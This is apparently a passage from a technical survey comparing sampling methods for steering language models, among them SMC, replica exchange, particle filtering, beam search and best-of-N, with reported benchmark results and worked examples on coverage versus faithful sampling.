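In *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) revise partial texts by exchanging them between levels of different length. They keep one text of one chunk, one of two chunks, and so on up to full length. To exchange two neighbours, the sampler removes the last chunk of the longer text and writes a new chunk at the end of the shorter one. If w is the weight that SMC would give a chunk, the exchange succeeds with probability

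min(1, w(new chunk) / w(removed chunk))

Good openings can thus move up to full length, while weaker texts move down and lose their endings. Replacing the opening of a 16-chunk text takes 16 successful exchanges, so this method also needs many rounds to revise early choices.

The main target in the experiments was the base distribution raised to the fourth power, which is a reward tilt with the text's log-probability as the reward and β = 3. Some runs also favoured chunks in which the model was more certain of each token. None used an external reward. He and colleagues compared 15 SMC particles with 30 rounds of replica exchange at the same budget. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and only the power target, SMC answered 77.0% of problems correctly, replica exchange 74.6%, and ordinary low-temperature sampling 68.5%. Best-of-N was about as accurate as SMC.

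When He and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of several outputs was correct, replica exchange improved more than SMC as the number of outputs grew, and eventually overtook it. SMC's outputs were often similar to each other, and the result suggests that replica exchange's were more varied. It does not show which sampler is closer to the target, because the study measured only whether answers were correct.

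### Moving particles instead of copying them

*Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors* (Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes resampling. At each step, the method computes how fast each particle's log-weight would rise or fall relative to the average. It then solves N equations in N unknowns to find a smooth flow that moves the particles to cancel most of these changes, which keeps them equally weighted without any copying.

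The method was tested on 256-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, for which the exact target can be computed. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the 256 particles of a run and the target, averaged over five problems. DriftLite also uses a corrective flow, but a simpler one that still needs resampling.

| Method | MMD |
|---|---|
| SMC with reward gradients, no resampling | 0.876 |
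| SMC with reward gradients, resampling at every step | 0.148 |
| DriftLite, resampling at every step | 0.085 |
| Interacting particle guidance | 0.012 |

Resampling at every step gave the two baselines a perfect effective sample size, but their samples were 7 to 12 times as far from the target. The comparison uses all the samples from each run, so the distance reflects both errors in the output distribution and a lack of variety among the samples.

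A protein experiment separates the two more clearly. The sampler had to infer a protein's shape from distances between its parts, which don't depend on its orientation. Two independent samples from the target should therefore differ by a rotation of 126.5° on average. With 16 particles, the average was 122.1° for interacting particle guidance and 126.9° for a variant of it, but less than 1° for SMC and DriftLite, which returned near copies of one structure within a run. The output laws of SMC and DriftLite could still have the right mix of orientations if that structure's orientation varied from run to run.

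The other protein results fit this reading. With interacting particle guidance, the best of the 16 structures was 1.3 Å from the true shape, compared with 8.1 Å for SMC. The average structure was only slightly closer, at 7.9 Å against 8.1 Å, so the method mainly gave the user more distinct candidates. It took 126.0 seconds per protein, compared with 125.7 for SMC and 460.6 for DriftLite.

The method needs a differentiable reward and a continuous state, so it does not apply directly to text tokens. Kalaivanan and colleagues also warn that it may fail to move particles between widely separated groups of good outputs when the reward gradient is weak. They suggest using a weaker flow and making the rest of the correction with weights and resampling.

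## Does faithful sampling matter if the aim is one good answer?

Someone who wants one correct solution to a mathematics problem doesn't need a sampler that returns different correct solutions in the right proportions. If a correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, the target as β goes to infinity is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. A sampler within a total variation (TV) distance d of this target is correct at least 1 − d of the time, so faithful sampling is enough. But it isn't necessary. Suppose 90% of the base model's correct solutions use algebra and 10% use geometry. A sampler could return a correct geometric solution every time and still be at a TV distance of at least 0.9 from the target.

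At a finite β, exact sampling can be worse than best-of-n when the aim is one good answer. In the two-outcome example at β = 5, exact sampling gives a reward-1 output 60% of the time, while best-of-256 gives one 92% of the time.

### SMC on individual mathematics problems

Papers that compare SMC with best-of-N on mathematics usually report an average over a benchmark, which could hide losses on many problems. Golowich and colleagues therefore compared the two methods problem by problem on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on two years of AIME. Both methods drew 32 samples from a small Qwen2.5 model and used the same process reward model. Each ran 100 times per problem and returned the highest-scoring candidate.

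SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, and more accurate on most AIME problems. With 100 runs, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the consistent direction across problems is better evidence than a small gain or loss on any one of them.

However, the methods used different amounts of computation. On MATH500, SMC scored each partial solution after every block of at most 64 tokens, so a 2,048-token solution needed at least 32 scores, compared with one for best-of-N. Golowich and colleagues describe computing these scores as the main computational bottleneck.

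They then tested whether better scores for partial solutions make SMC more accurate, as their theory of sampling error suggests. On ten MATH500 problems, they varied the reward model's inverse temperature, λ. Raising λ pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1. For each λ, they estimated the chi-square divergence between the distributions of partial solutions under the exact values and under the scores. They measured the accuracy of a random final particle so that choosing the best one could not mask the effect. Contrary to their expectation, a larger divergence often went with higher accuracy.

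They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also miss some modes of the target, meaning distinct groups of likely outputs. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a solution can open in three ways:

| Opening | Base probability | Chance of a correct ending |
|---|---|---|
| Easy method | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Hard method | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Probable mistake | 0.4 | 0.03 |

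The reward model gives these chances exactly, and the tilt raises the corresponding odds to the power λ. The particle method resamples a very large population of particles once after the opening, and the base model then finishes each solution.

| λ | Chi-square divergence | Accuracy of a random particle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 28% |
| 1 | 0 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 54% |
| 4 | 1,290 | 59% |

At λ = 4, 96% of the particles use the easy method. The divergence is very large because 4% of the base model's correct solutions begin with a probable mistake, and sampling with the sharpened scores almost never keeps solutions that begin this way. Losing them doesn't harm a user who needs only one correct solution.

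Golowich and colleagues conclude that, for tasks that need only one good answer, theorists should study whether the sampler covers some part of the target distribution. Their evidence comes from only ten problems, and they did not test their explanation. Sharpening also changes the scores of finished solutions, so some of the gain may come from stronger selection at the end.

### Particle filtering and beam search

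*Rollout Roulette* compares particle filtering with greedier ways of using a process reward model. Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions, and DVTS runs several such searches in parallel. Particle filtering selects partial solutions at random, favoring those with higher scores, so a correct solution with a low-scoring first step can survive.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and the number of AIME 2024 problems solved out of 30, with a budget of 32 generations.

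| Model | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.8%, 1 | 76.2%, 5 | 76.6%, 4 | 79.3%, 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 81.8%, 4 | 83.0%, 4 | 82.8%, 5 | 84.6%, 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.6%, 5 | 86.9%, 7 | 84.6%, 6 | 87.7%, 10 |

Particle filtering came first in every row, though some margins are small. The gap between 86.9% and 87.7%, for example, is four problems. The paper also reports that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times as fast as DVTS, the next best method. To match particle filtering with a budget of 8, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with Llama-3.2-1B and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B.

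Two further claims compare small models with larger ones from 2024. With four particles, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B passed GPT-4o's 76.2% on MATH500. With 32 particles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B slightly exceeded o1-preview's 87.0%, but it solved 10 AIME problems to o1-preview's 12.

These results do not depend on faithful sampling. At the end of each run, an outcome reward model scores the finished solutions, and the particle with the highest score is the answer. *Rollout Roulette* notes that a weighted majority vote would represent the distribution better, but follows the usual practice to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

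The paper's test of ways to combine step scores supports the same conclusion. Both the paper's stated target and its default weights multiply the scores of all the steps, but accuracy rose fastest as the budget grew when the reward model scored the whole partial solution at once.

Greedier selection is not always better, though, since beam search performed worse than particle filtering. This is compatible with the ten-problem experiment, because moderate sharpening removes hopeless partial solutions, while always keeping only the top scorers also removes good solutions that started badly. The best setting depends on how reliable the early scores are.

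### SMC as evolutionary search

Millard and colleagues explain the success of degenerate samplers by comparing SMC to an evolutionary algorithm. The proposal mutates each candidate, the weight measures its fitness, and resampling selects the parents of the next generation. In the limit of strong selection, a single parent produces N children and the best child becomes the next parent. In this analogy, a low effective sample size (ESS) is just a sign of strong selection.

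This view suits their task of solving differential equations from a few measurements. Each problem has one true solution, but the diffusion model and the formula that scores a candidate's fit both contain errors, so an exact sample from the distribution they define together may not solve the equation.

They therefore changed the target to the guided proposal's output distribution multiplied by the fit term raised to a power ρ, which acts like a tilt strength. With the same guided proposal and four particles, the new target gave smaller errors than the original on nine of ten tasks, even at ρ = 1.

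In a separate test with six tasks and two proposals, raising ρ from 5 to 500 reduced the average error in all twelve comparisons. On one task, the error fell from 13.4% to 7.9%. The higher values of ρ also made the ESS collapse, even as accuracy improved. Raising ρ to 1,000 increased the error in eight of the twelve comparisons. Each average covers only 20 runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but Millard and colleagues agree that ρ needs tuning for each problem.

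### A correct candidate has to survive

A final selector can only choose from the particles that remain. If 32 independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, at least one will be correct in 97% of runs. If all 32 particles instead continue one opening that contains a fatal mistake, even a perfect selector will fail. Giannone and colleagues found that overconfident early scores can remove solutions that might have succeeded. In Ahmadi and colleagues' experiments, preserving lineages raised the share of problems with at least one correct particle.

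More particles can partly make up for a weak reward model. *Rollout Roulette* compared several process reward models on 100 MATH500 questions. EurusPRM-Stage2 did poorly with few particles but eventually matched the best reward model as the number of particles grew.

Finding one good answer requires coverage, a weaker requirement than a small TV distance. The output distribution covers the target well if it gives a reasonable probability to every event that is likely under the target. If good solutions make up half of the target and each run returns one with probability 5%, then 60 independent runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reliable checker can then pick one out.

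The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues for methods that don't look ahead also applies to coverage, a weaker aim than faithful sampling. The bound holds only for very few particles. With so few, and with long enough outputs of T steps, these methods cannot guarantee that every event with at least half of the target's probability has a probability of even T^(−1/5) in their samples, which is about 6% for a million steps.

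### Sharper selection trusts the reward more

In the three-opening example, sharpening helped because the scores ranked the openings correctly. Suppose the reward model swaps the scores of the easy and hard methods. Accuracy then falls from 38% at λ = 1 to 35% at λ = 2 and 31% at λ = 4. Sharper scores still shift samples away from the probable mistake, but they also concentrate them on the hard method. The winner's curse adds to the problem at the end of the run, when the highest-scoring answer may be overrated.

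Noisy measurements had a similar effect in one experiment by Millard and colleagues, which simulated two reacting chemicals. The table shows the average error in the chemicals' concentrations for two samplers that use the same guided proposal.

| Measurement noise | Original target | Altered target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.01 | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| 0.02 | 12.6% | 16.2% |

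The altered target gives the measurements extra influence, so the sampler probably fits some of their noise. But the altered target had smaller errors for the chemicals' diffusion rates at every noise level, and in a system with three species the two samplers' concentration errors were nearly equal. Combining the altered target with a more accurate proposal reduced the concentration error at the highest noise level to 8.6%, so the proposal mattered more than the choice of target.

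### When the proportions matter

Some uses depend on how often each kind of output appears. Suppose a base model refuses 10% of a certain type of borderline request, and the reward is 1 higher for a refusal. At β = 1, the target distribution refuses 23% of these requests. One-step weighting with four draws refuses 18%, best-of-4 refuses 34% and best-of-32 refuses 97%. With enough draws, best-of-N turns a mild preference for refusing into a near-certainty because it uses only the ranking of the rewards, not the size of the difference. An operator who set β to get a particular refusal rate would need a sampler that closely matches the target.

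Uncertainty estimates also need samples in the right proportions. With a finite number of particles, the weighted share of correct particles is a biased estimate of the target's accuracy, contrary to a theorem in *Rollout Roulette*. In the two-outcome example, the weighted share of reward-1 outputs averages 0.039 with four particles, while the target's share is 0.60. As written, the paper's algorithm also resamples in proportion to the exponential of each weight instead of the weight itself, which gives a different distribution.

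Agreement among particles can also be misleading. If 32 solutions share an opening that contains a wrong assumption, they may all reach the same wrong answer. A user who treats them as independent votes would take their agreement as strong evidence for that answer.

The table sorts common uses by what they require from the sampler.

| Use | Requirement | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or code with a reliable checker | One high-scoring output | Share of problems with a correct final particle |
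| Mathematics with a learned reward model | One high-scoring output, and a reward that ranks the best candidates correctly | Accuracy of the returned answer |
| Equations with one solution and clean measurements | One high-scoring output | Error on cases with a known solution |
| Images or protein designs to choose from | Coverage of the main modes | Number of clearly different outputs in a run |
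| Simulations where several solutions fit the data | Coverage to find the alternatives, the target's distribution to say how likely each is | Comparison with exact samples on small cases |
| Confidence estimates | The target's distribution, with enough independent particles | Error of the estimated probabilities across repeated runs |
| Refusal rates | The target's distribution | Rate over many independent runs |
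| Replies to many users | The target's distribution | Rewards and other properties of one reply per run |

If β is meant to limit how far a chat service's replies move from the base model, a high reward on each reply does not show that the limit holds.
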